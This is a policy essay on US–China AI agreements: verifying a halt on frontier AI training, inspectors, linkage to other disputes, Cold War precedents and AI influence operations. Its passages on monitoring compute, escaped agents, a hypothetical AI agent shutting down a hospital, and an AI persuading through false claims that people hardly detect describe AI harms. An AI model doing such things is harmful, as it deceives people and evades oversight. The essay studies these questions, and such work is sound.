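The methods for checking compliance that are closest to ready are also the ones the party would find most threatening, which makes it hard to leave party rule aside. One such method, a programme that rewards Chinese scientists for informing on a state project, would challenge the party's authority over them, whereas foreigners would learn nothing about Chinese politics from a power meter on a cable.

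Negotiators could not avoid this by limiting chips alone, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations, barely enough to trigger monitoring, would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. Their draft therefore also restricts research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) later listed 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warned that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

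A halt also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause while their computing power keeps growing. A secret project then needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other country less time to respond. The pause can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the pause to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to China in particular. If the party considers foreign inspectors very politically damaging, a halt will become unattractive to it sooner.

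### Inspectors and control over researchers

Chips that can train a language model can also match faces from street cameras. American inspectors checking that 5,000 chips in a Chinese data centre were not training a forbidden model might read the code and find that the police were using the chips to track an ethnic minority. Under the draft treaty, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. American officials would then hold evidence of repression that their government had promised not to use, and that promise would protect the party even though it did not mention party rule.

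Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting what inspectors see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors point their own cameras at the chips to confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters any. The *Fingerprinting* paper proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would record traffic for later checks without requiring both governments to trust the same processor. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. But inspectors who see less of a data centre's work are less likely to notice a hidden training run.

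A halt would also increase the state's control over AI at home. Chinese officials would have to register every sizeable group of chips, decide which research was legal and track the people able to do such work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so this would be a small group to watch. They admit that governments could misuse such powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

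That answer compares a halt with a race and barely addresses conditions in China. No independent court or newspaper there could stop officials from using a list of researchers to punish critics. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as transparency and narrow legal powers, and Baker and colleagues would confine verification to large-scale computing. These safeguards would do little to restrain the party if its own officials ran the domestic system.

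But the party already has much of this control. Sheehan describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, and Beijing could extend it to chips and researchers on its own. An agreement would add foreign approval. Officials who barred a scientist from her field would tell her that Washington had demanded the ban. The party would also keep its existing tools for censorship and surveillance under a halt, but could lose the better ones that more capable AI might provide.

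### When Beijing links AI to other disputes

Narrow agreements work best if Beijing keeps AI separate from its other disputes with Washington, and its record gives reason to doubt that it will. It has broken off climate and military talks over other issues. Chinese representatives have pressed for relief from export controls in talks about AI, at Geneva in 2024 and in the meetings that Beall described in Townhall. Critics can therefore argue that an AI agreement would give Beijing one more form of cooperation to withhold whenever it objected to American conduct.

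Sheehan and Singer reply that Washington should refuse to exchange chips for safety. Sheehan argues that AI safety takes sustained effort, which officials will not make if they see it as a concession to another country. If Beijing wants only chips, he thinks the Americans should leave the talks. His parallel approach also limits the harm when talks stop, because laboratories in both countries could keep testing their own models, using what they had already learned from each other.

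This reply is weaker for an incident channel, because the two governments would need the channel most in the kind of crisis in which Beijing has cut off other contacts. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Andrade expects their shared vulnerability to keep it open. Beijing would have a reason to call if a Chinese AI agent had shut down an American hospital and Beijing feared retaliation, but much less reason to answer American questions about an accident it hoped to hide.

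A suspension would do the most damage during a verified halt. Suppose an American president told a Chinese audience that the party had no right to rule, and Beijing sent the inspectors home in protest. Washington could no longer see inside Chinese data centres and might have only weeks to decide whether American companies should resume training. If Gan is right, losing the inspections would be more dangerous in the second year of a halt than in the first.

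The draft treaty has some protection against this. Operators must switch off their chips if inspectors cannot confirm that the use is lawful, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. Negotiators could add a sentence saying that inspections continue whatever the two governments say about each other. Beijing could still expel the inspectors, but that would then openly break the AI agreement, a more serious step than cancelling a meeting.

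The two governments are far from such an agreement. McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reported. But if the governments ever reached an agreement, the president would have to consider whether it would survive that speech, even if the terms left him free to give it.

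## What earlier agreements did for the governments that signed them

For almost a century, American presidents have made agreements with governments whose fall they would have welcomed. We can use that record to test two claims in this dispute. The first is that a government must accept a rival's right to rule before the two can limit weapons. The second is that such agreements keep the rival in power longer. A single weapons agreement made without that acceptance would disprove the first claim as a general rule. The second is harder to test because nobody knows how long the rival would have lasted without the agreement.

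Not all six cases in the table are strictly arms control agreements. The 1933 exchange concerned diplomatic recognition, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 dealt mainly with borders and the conduct of states.

| Case | What Washington promised about the other regime | What Washington stopped | What became of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1933 | Non-interference, within the limits of American law | Refusing to recognise it | Lasted until 1991 |
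| Cuba, 1962 | No invasion, on conditions | A naval blockade | Outlived Fidel Castro, who died in 2016 |
| Soviet Union, 1972–75 | Non-interference and respect for its choice of political system | Some public criticism, for a few years | Collapsed in 1991 |
| Soviet Union under Reagan, 1981–88 | Nothing new about its political system | Very little | Collapsed three years after the last Reagan summit in Moscow |
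| Libya, 2003 | No published promise to protect Muammar Gaddafi | Sanctions and diplomatic isolation | Rebels with NATO air support overthrew it in 2011 |
| North Korea, 2018 | "Security guarantees", undefined | Some large military exercises and much public criticism | Kim Jong Un kept power and his nuclear weapons |

### The pledge of 1933

In a diplomatic note in August 1920, the State Department (1920) explained why it would not recognise the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia three years earlier. The department said it was an "incontestable fact" that they did not rule with the consent of most Russians, but it based its refusal on their bad faith. Soviet leaders had boasted that their promises of non-interference would not bind the Communist International (Comintern), the organisation in Moscow that promoted revolution abroad with Soviet money.

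President Franklin Roosevelt ended this policy on 16 November 1933. In letters published as *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933), Soviet foreign minister Litvinov promised to respect America's right to "order its own life within its own jurisdiction in its own way". He also promised that his government would restrain its officials, and any organisation it funded, from spreading propaganda for the violent overthrow of the American political order, and would keep groups with that aim off Soviet territory. Roosevelt replied that the executive branch would do the same for the Soviet Union, within the limits of the Constitution and the law.

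Moscow thus received a written guarantee, although Washington had sought the pledge to protect itself from communist agitation. Washington also gave up a real challenge to Soviet rule. According to the State Department's *List of Papers*, Washington had until that day recognised a financial attaché, Serge Ughet, who represented the government the Bolsheviks had overthrown. It stopped recognising him and the old Russian consuls, and told American diplomats everywhere to begin cordial relations with their Soviet colleagues.

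The pledge soon failed. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, a State Department telegram from the summer of 1935, records that Washington had decided by August 1934 that Moscow broke the pledge whenever Comintern meetings on Soviet soil discussed the American Communist Party's work. In July and August 1935 the Comintern held a world congress in Moscow, where American communists spoke. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, Bullitt (1935) described delivering a protest to Nikolai Krestinski, the deputy foreign minister, who replied that he could reject it unread if it concerned the congress.

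The Soviet government formally replied that it had accepted no obligations regarding the Comintern, the loophole the State Department had described in 1920. Litvinov had used the same defence with Britain in 1921, six months after the two countries signed a trade agreement that banned hostile propaganda. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal survey of these quarrels, reports that Washington answered the Soviet note with a press statement because a second formal protest might have damaged relations further. The American and Soviet governments kept their ambassadors in place and became allies against Germany in 1941, though each still believed the other's system was illegitimate.

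Roosevelt's promise also left private Americans free to campaign against the Soviet government, because it covered only what the executive could lawfully do. Another State Department telegram quotes an August 1935 statement in which the Soviet ambassador in Washington complained of a campaign by "some persons in this country" against his government and its form of government. The same promise to Beijing today would leave newspapers, churches and exile groups free to campaign against Communist Party rule.

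There is little sign that American recognition prolonged Soviet rule. It brought Moscow hardly any money, because the talks on old Russian debts and new credits stalled in 1934 and ended without a settlement in January 1935. Washington had proposed a settlement of $150 million. The Soviet side wanted a 20-year credit worth twice whatever it repaid, and Roosevelt refused to lend directly. The gain in status is harder to dismiss. TIME wrote in 1935 that Russians had been happy to see recognition as "moral approval", and that the Soviet press was now hiding the American charge of bad faith from them. A government that controls the newspapers can keep benefiting from a foreign endorsement after it has been withdrawn. But Stalin held power mainly through terror and later through victory in war, and he would have had both without American recognition.

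### Kennedy's narrower promise

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a better test of the first claim, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked for a promise about Cuba's internal politics and did not get it. On 26 October 1962 he asked Washington not to invade Cuba or support anyone who might. The next day he also asked the United States to respect Cuba's sovereignty and undertake "not to interfere in its internal affairs". Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, offered to lift the naval blockade and give "assurances against an invasion of Cuba" once the United Nations had arrangements to check that the missiles were gone. Dobrynin, in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported that the president's brother Robert made him the same offer in person. The Americans also promised privately to remove their missiles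 from Turkey.

On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev accepted a US promise not to invade Cuba. The promise covered only one kind of attack, but nuclear war was close enough that he had little time to bargain for a better one.

The promise stayed vague. Kennedy had made it conditional on arrangements that were never set up, because Castro refused to admit inspectors. In December Khrushchev asked for a formal commitment registered with the United Nations. Kennedy answered that he also needed assurance that Cuba would not attack its neighbours. A later memorandum in the State Department's published records describes an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down".

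Khrushchev saw that Kennedy's side of the deal was harder to verify than his own. He wrote that anyone could watch Soviet ships carry the missiles away, but Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and would have to keep that promise for years. Khrushchev also hoped the promise would outlast Kennedy's presidency, and it did. No later president invaded Cuba in the decades of Castro's rule.

Washington kept its side of the weapons agreement that protected Castro's regime, but it went on trying to bring him down. It maintained its trade embargo, and in 1963 Kennedy approved new sabotage operations. A Senate committee later established that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was still involved in plots to kill Castro in 1965.

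Of the six cases, Cuba best supports the second claim. Kennedy promised not to invade, which ruled out the surest way to remove Castro. But later presidents had their own reasons not to invade, such as the likely casualties and the danger of war with Moscow. The regime also depended heavily on Soviet subsidies, and then survived their loss in 1991. The promise probably helped Castro, but it can't explain why his government lasted so long.

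### Détente in writing

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two weapons agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range launchers on each side. Neither has a clause on political systems. Three days later they signed a separate political declaration, the Basic Principles of Relations. In it, they declared that differences in ideology and social systems were no obstacle to normal relations based on sovereignty, equality and non-interference in internal affairs.

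The political promise was therefore made in a separate declaration alongside the arms agreements. Beijing could try to use the Shenzhen action plan in the same way.

Washington went further at Helsinki on 1 August 1975, when it and 34 other governments signed the Final Act of a conference on European security. They agreed to respect each state's right "freely to choose and develop its political, social, economic and cultural systems". Wang Yi explained "respect" in very similar terms in September 2026. If his wording amounts to a guarantee of party rule, the United States gave Moscow one in 1975. But the governments also promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and to make it easier for families to reunite across borders. They agreed to give notice of large military manoeuvres, a distant precedent for an incident channel.

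The United States and the Soviet Union had joined the partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without any political declaration of this kind, so Moscow had not always demanded one in return for arms control. Brezhnev wanted one in the 1970s partly because he wanted the Soviet Union to be treated as an equal.

### What Washington held back

Détente affected what American presidents would say and do. In June 1974 Nixon told graduates of the Naval Academy that the United States could not make transforming other societies the aim of its foreign policy. In the summer of 1975 President Gerald Ford, about to leave for Helsinki, declined to meet Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist whom Moscow had expelled for his writing on the Soviet labour camps. Advisers had warned Ford that a meeting would offend the Soviet leaders. No equally clear example is publicly known from the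 AI talks of 2026.

The restraint did not last. Ronald Reagan attacked Ford over the snub while challenging him for the 1976 Republican nomination, and the party's platform that year praised Solzhenitsyn. President Jimmy Carter wrote to the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov within weeks of taking office in 1977. Brezhnev protested angrily against interference, but his negotiators kept working on SALT II, a second treaty limiting long-range weapons, which he and Carter signed in June 1979. The American-funded station Radio Liberty broadcast to Soviet listeners throughout.

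Soviet leaders thus obtained a promise of non-interference, but they considered later American conduct a breach of it. Mazarr and colleagues quote the historian Adam Ulam, who judged in 1979 that Americans had too readily treated détente as permission "to meddle in the domestic affairs of the USSR" and that this had contributed to détente's failure. The pledge was therefore of some disadvantage to Washington, because each later American challenge gave Moscow a grievance.

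### Congress and the right to leave

Nixon planned to reward Soviet cooperation with trade. Under an October 1972 agreement, the United States would lower its tariff on Soviet goods to the ordinary rate, and Moscow would pay part of its wartime debt. Only Congress could approve the lower tariff. Two months before the agreement, the Soviet government had begun charging emigrants for their higher education, a tax that fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel.

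Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the trade bill. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to any communist country that restricted emigration, unless the president obtained a waiver on the ground that this would promote freer emigration. The House adopted their amendment by 319 votes to 80 in December 1973, and the Senate passed its version by 88 to 0 a year later. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had tried to save the bargain by getting private Soviet assurances about emigration, but Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 people to leave each year, and the Soviet foreign minister denied agreeing to any number. Congress also limited new loans to Moscow from the government's Export-Import Bank to $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow refused to put the trade agreement into force.

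Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union followed the general state of US–Soviet relations more closely than it followed the Jackson–Vanik amendment. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973, when Kissinger was relying on private diplomacy, and about 13,000 left in 1975, after the amendment became law. The number rose to about 51,000 in 1979, the year of SALT II, and fell below 1,000 in 1984, when relations were terrible. Supporters of the amendment could still argue that Moscow let people leave in 1979 partly because it hoped for a waiver of the amendment's trade restrictions.

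When Congress refused to separate trade from the treatment of Soviet citizens, Moscow gave up the trade agreement but kept the missile treaty and went on negotiating about weapons. It evidently valued the limits on American missiles and missile defences for their own sake. An AI agreement that Beijing wanted for its own safety might survive a similar fight with Congress, but one it had accepted in return for chips could end as soon as Congress blocked chip sales.

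### Did détente prolong Soviet rule?

Critics have argued since the 1970s that détente rescued a failing Soviet system with credits, grain and status, and Pottinger and Gallagher apply that argument to China. In July 1972 the United States offered the Soviet Union up to $750 million in credit over three years to buy American grain. The Soviet harvest was failing, and that summer the Soviets bought around a quarter of the American wheat crop at subsidised prices.

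Credit of $250 million a year equalled only about 0.04 per cent of Soviet output, which CIA analysts thought was about half of American output, or some $600 billion a year. But food mattered to the party far more than one would guess from that figure. In 1962 Soviet troops had shot workers who protested against food prices in the southern city of Novocherkassk, and in 1970 similar protests had brought down the communist leader of Poland. Imported grain let Brezhnev keep meat in the shops without raising prices.

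The Soviet Union could replace American grain, however. When Carter embargoed most sales in January 1980 to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought from Argentina and other exporters, and Reagan lifted the embargo the next year. Brezhnev gained much more from oil than from Washington. World oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and the Soviet Union was one of the largest producers. Oil revenue may have been enough to keep the regime in power through the 1970s without détente.

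Mazarr and colleagues argue that détente did not help the Soviet system. They note that to get it, Brezhnev gave up the pursuit of nuclear superiority and accepted a Western position in Berlin that Khrushchev had risked war to deny. They cite the historian Sergei Radchenko's point that Soviet planners often failed to use the Western technology they obtained. They rely most on another historian, Vladislav Zubok, who argues that contact with the West showed Soviet citizens other ways to live and weakened their belief that their own system was superior. The regime also justified itself as the people's protector against hostile capitalists, which was harder to do while its leaders were embracing American presidents.

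Zubok adds that Western investment led Soviet leaders to hope for growth without reform, which weakened support for changes that might have repaired the economy. Mazarr and colleagues count this as evidence that détente hastened the crisis. Critics could use the same evidence to argue that détente prolonged Soviet rule, since the Soviet Union fell apart while Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming it. If détente let Brezhnev put off reform for a decade, it may have weakened the system and still given it extra years. Whether it did depends on whether reform in the 1970s would have saved the party or brought it down sooner, and historians cannot settle that.

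Mazarr and colleagues also say that people were losing faith in the system by the late 1960s, especially after Soviet troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Because this loss of faith began before détente and continued throughout it, it equally weakens the charge that détente interrupted a collapse and their own claim that détente deserves much credit for the loss of faith.

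Smaller communist states offer a rough comparison. Albania stayed out of détente and was the only European state besides Andorra that took no part in the Helsinki conference. Its communists lost power in 1992. Romania had normal American tariffs, which Congress denied to the Soviet Union, from 1975 to 1988, and two American presidents visited the country. Its regime fell in December 1989, slightly earlier than Albania's. Both governments fell in the wake of Soviet decisions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of American policy, but it doesn't support the idea that trade and status kept communist rulers in power much longer.

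### The Helsinki effect

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the strongest case that an agreement with Moscow weakened communist rule. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), he argues that communist governments accepted the human rights terms of the Helsinki Final Act because they wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and better relations with the West. They expected to ignore those terms at home. But Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, and dissidents now had a promise their own rulers had signed.

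In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of violations. Its members passed their reports to Western embassies and journalists, and Western radio stations broadcast them to Soviet listeners. Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance with the Final Act. American diplomats could raise the cases of individual prisoners at the follow-up conferences the signatories had agreed to hold. In Czechoslovakia the playwright Václav Havel and others launched Charter 77, a petition that asked the government to honour the rights it had confirmed at Helsinki. Thomas thinks this network made repression more damaging to the governments that used it, kept independent groups alive and influenced what reformers around Gorbachev thought a normal European country should do.

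The human rights terms did not stop the Soviet police from crushing such a group. They arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a camp and five in exile. The few members of the Moscow group who were still free dissolved it in 1982. Thomas's account is more persuasive for Czechoslovakia, where Havel became president in December 1989, than for the Soviet Union, where falling oil prices and Gorbachev's choices explain much of what happened without Helsinki. The account does show that an agreement can contain a guarantee for a regime and still give its opponents something to use.

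Dissidents could use the document only because Western governments, at first led mainly by the West Europeans, had insisted that it include human rights. The AI texts of 2026 contain no human rights promises for Chinese dissidents to quote. The nearest equivalent in any proposed AI agreement is the whistleblower protection in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would help people who reported forbidden research but not people who wanted elections.

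### Reagan's pairing of talks and attacks

Reagan told the British Parliament on 8 June 1982 that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism "on the ash-heap of history". Three weeks later his negotiators opened talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. In a secret directive signed in January 1983, he instructed the government both to encourage a gradual move towards pluralism inside the Soviet Union, as far as outsiders could, and to negotiate agreements that served American interests. Richard Pipes, the historian on whom Pottinger and Gallagher rely, had drafted much of the directive.

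In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. Six months earlier Reagan had stood in Berlin and called on Gorbachev to tear down the wall. When he went to Moscow in May 1988 to bring the treaty into force, he first met at the American ambassador's residence with almost a hundred dissidents and Jews who had been refused permission to emigrate. Gorbachev's officials were annoyed, but the treaty still took effect two days later. The first claim therefore does not hold as a general rule, because a communist government agreed to deep cuts and foreign inspectors with a president who openly said its system had no future.

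Reagan's assurances to the Soviet Union were about war. Mazarr and colleagues record that he kept to the limits of SALT II, showed flexibility over missiles in Europe, and by 1983 was sending word to Soviet officials that he did not mean to threaten them. At their first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, he and Gorbachev declared that neither would seek military superiority. These assurances reduced the fear of attack but did not settle the ideological dispute. Nixon and Kissinger, who had built détente, thought Reagan had become naive about Gorbachev.

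The inspections came only once the Soviet Union had a leader who was already loosening the party's grip. In Reagan's first term, when old-style Soviet leaders were still in charge, his approach produced no nuclear arms treaty. Soviet negotiators left the talks in November 1983, after new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Mazarr and colleagues quote Zubok, who thinks American pressure in those years strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to answer in kind. Soviet fears of a surprise attack in 1983 became serious enough to alarm Reagan.

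Reagan's admirers believe that pressure helped produce a leader like Gorbachev and made him ready to deal. Mazarr and colleagues favor the view of Reagan's biographer Max Boot, who thinks Gorbachev reformed out of humane conviction while the economy was struggling but far from collapse. On either reading, the treaty did not keep the regime in power. The treaty also gives little reason to hope that Xi would admit inspectors while an American president was denouncing the party, because Xi has spent his years in office tightening the party's control.

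### Libya and North Korea

A nervous government is most likely to remember the case of Libya. In December 2003, after secret talks with American and British officials, Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. No published agreement promised to protect his rule, but the negotiators had let him understand that they wanted him to change his policies, not to step down. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

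Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. When his forces closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with China abstaining. NATO aircraft then attacked his army for seven months. In April, President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels killed him in October.

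Disarmament improved Gaddafi's standing and income for several years, but it did not save him when Libyans rebelled in 2011. It is unclear whether he fell because he had disarmed. Much of his nuclear equipment was still in crates in 2003, so he might not have had a usable bomb by 2011 even if he had kept the program. In March 2011, North Korea's Foreign Ministry nonetheless called the Libyan bargain a trick to disarm a country before invading it.

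After Libya, any weak government will think betrayal more likely. But a firmer American promise would hardly have helped Gaddafi, who lacked the means to make attacking him too dangerous. The governments that bombed him argued that a massacre was coming, and they would have argued the same if he had held a written guarantee. His case therefore gives Beijing little reason to insist on a firm American promise to respect party rule.

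North Korea already had nuclear weapons when Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018. In their joint statement, Trump "committed to provide security guarantees" to North Korea, and Kim reaffirmed his commitment to the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. The statement does not define the guarantees. They might have ruled out only an American attack, or also American efforts to undermine Kim's government.

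Trump suspended the large annual exercise that American and South Korean forces had planned for August. In January 2018 he had presented a North Korean defector to Congress and described the regime's cruelty at length, but after the Singapore summit he mostly praised Kim. In December 2019 the United States declined to support a Security Council meeting on human rights in North Korea, so the meeting did not take place. The US Treasury did sanction three senior North Korean officials in December 2018 over censorship and other abuses. Still, this is the clearest recent case of a government giving a guarantee through its conduct, because Washington talked less about the regime's crimes while it hoped for a weapons agreement.

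The United States got very little for the promise of security that Trump gave Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018. Their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal because they could not agree on how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for how much disarmament. Kim never gave up a warhead. In 2022 he resumed tests of missiles that could reach the United States and had a law passed that declared North Korea's nuclear status irreversible. Trump's promise, though unusually warm for an American president, did not outweigh the safety that Kim got from the weapons. Praise from Trump may have helped Kim at home, but his family had already ruled for 70 years despite American hostility.

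### Applying the record to China

These six cases come from four countries, and three concern the Soviet Union, so they are too few to estimate how often a guarantee makes a difference. The sample is also biased, since talks that failed quietly because one side demanded acceptance and the other refused would not appear in it. We can tell from these cases that acceptance was unnecessary in 1962 and 1987, but not how many other agreements the lack of it prevented.

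Each regime's fate seems to have depended more on its own strength than on the promises it held. Cuba had Soviet protection. North Korea had nuclear weapons and a Chinese ally, while Libya had neither. China is stronger than any of them and needs no American promise to deter an invasion. Its leaders would have more use for assurances if they thought advanced AI could make their nuclear weapons useless. None of the six governments had to fear that the agreement it signed would bring about such a change.

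Détente may have eroded Soviet rule in ways that would also work differently in China. Zubok describes a closed Soviet society that caught sight of Western life, but Chinese tourists and students have been travelling abroad in large numbers for decades, and the party still rules. Mazarr and colleagues themselves consider a Soviet-style collapse of China "exceedingly unlikely" and warn Washington against planning for one.

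Chinese leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse, which Xi blames on a party that stopped defending its beliefs. Brezhnev accepted the human rights terms of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act because he thought they were harmless, and Soviet newspapers printed them. Chinese officials know that dissidents then used the text to demand that the government keep its commitments, so they are unlikely to accept similar terms in an agreement about AI.

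## Agreements to limit AI influence operations

An agreement to limit AI influence operations would have to address political speech, unlike rules about missile launches or escaped AI agents, because it would limit what one state may say to another state's people. If Washington promised not to use AI to turn Chinese citizens against their political system, it would be giving up a way of challenging party rule and guaranteeing that rule in writing.

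Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative already contains such language. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also lists non-interference in a country's political and social systems among the principles of trustworthy AI.

Americans have their own reasons to want limits, since Chinese operators have posed as American citizens and even as American officials. The difficulty is writing a rule that bans forged identities without also banning news broadcasts.

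### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The research team came mainly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

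Compared with a control chat, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 points, and elite debaters by 8.3 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

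The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how fast they produce information. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The slower systems also made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false ones.

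In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control chat, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If a government held such conversations with one in every hundred adults in another country, and they worked as well as in the experiment, average opinion there would move by about 0.13 points at first, of which about 0.02 would remain some months later. To have a larger effect, the government would have to reach far more people or talk to the same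 people repeatedly.

The participants were also paid volunteers in a free country discussing ordinary policies. A Chinese user who suspects that the police are watching might not spend 14 minutes discussing the party's right to rule with a stranger. The experiments show that a government could use AI to do the work of many skilled persuaders at once, but they provide little evidence on whether that would weaken the party.

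### What the two governments have done

The most detailed recent account of a Chinese operation comes from the records of a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT as a diary of "cyber special operations", as the official called them. OpenAI described the records in February 2026. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* that the work appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America that his or her public statements had broken the law. They forged documents from an American county court to get another dissident's social media account removed. They also spread a false obituary of a third, with photographs of a gravestone.

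AI did only part of this. The official asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be prime minister of Japan, and ChatGPT refused. CyberScoop reports that the official's later prompts indicated the campaign had gone ahead, and Taiwan News reports that the posts OpenAI found online did not come from ChatGPT. A refusal by one company's model evidently did not stop an operation that had other tools and plenty of staff.

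In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two smaller campaigns. Operators in one used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming AI data centres for high electricity bills. Operators in the other produced cartoons against American tariffs, with instructions to show Trump but leave out Xi. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reported that a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the data centre campaign. The company's staff had asked ChatGPT to polish a report on building believable Facebook personas that post about daily life and reply to one another.

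Hardly anyone outside the two networks responded to the posts. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the Chinese Embassy said it was not familiar with the research and rejected "groundless attacks". OpenAI has an interest in the subject. Clubic's *Des messages anti-IA générés avec ChatGPT* points out that the company is spending billions on American data centres and that it did not establish a direct link between the campaigns and the Chinese government.

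The United States has used false identities against the party too. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media (The Japan Times, 2024). Three former officials said that a small team used bogus identities to turn Chinese opinion against the government and leaked damaging intelligence to news outlets abroad. The campaign alleged, among other things, that party members were hiding ill-gotten money overseas, according to The Standard's *CIA bid to get Beijing chasing ghosts*. The officials said the stories were based in fact. Mendoza (2024), in *Trump reportedly used the CIA for a secret anti-China influence campaign*, noted that nobody outside the government knew whether the operation had continued under Biden.

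The campaign directly challenged party rule, and it did not need AI. Neither government confined itself to the other's public. The CIA also worked in Southeast Asia, Africa and the South Pacific, as *Trump Launched a Covert CIA Campaign to Smear China on Social Media* recounts from the Reuters report, and the Chinese official's plans included Japan. A promise by Washington and Beijing not to target each other's citizens would not protect the Japanese.

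### Harmful content or hidden authorship

China and Russia have long wanted international rules about the effects of information on governments. They joined Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing an International Code of Conduct for Information Security at the United Nations in September 2011. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs would have states cooperate in curbing information that undermines other countries' "political, economic and social stability" or their "spiritual and cultural environment". A true report about a corrupt minister could undermine either. The clause also covers information from any source, so a government might have to restrain its own newspapers.

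The four governments, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised version in January 2015. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) includes both versions. In the revised one, states pledge not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs "with the aim of undermining" their stability. This wording is narrower than the original because it concerns what states do and requires a hostile purpose. But another clause in both versions would bar a country from using its dominance in technology to threaten others' political security. Beijing could apply that clause to American companies whose AI models answer questions that Chinese models refuse.

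Washington and other governments rejected the 2011 draft, partly because of how it treated existing international law, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*. McKune thought the revised Code still raised serious human rights concerns. The Code would let governments restrict speech to protect national security or public order, terms that Chinese officials interpret very broadly.

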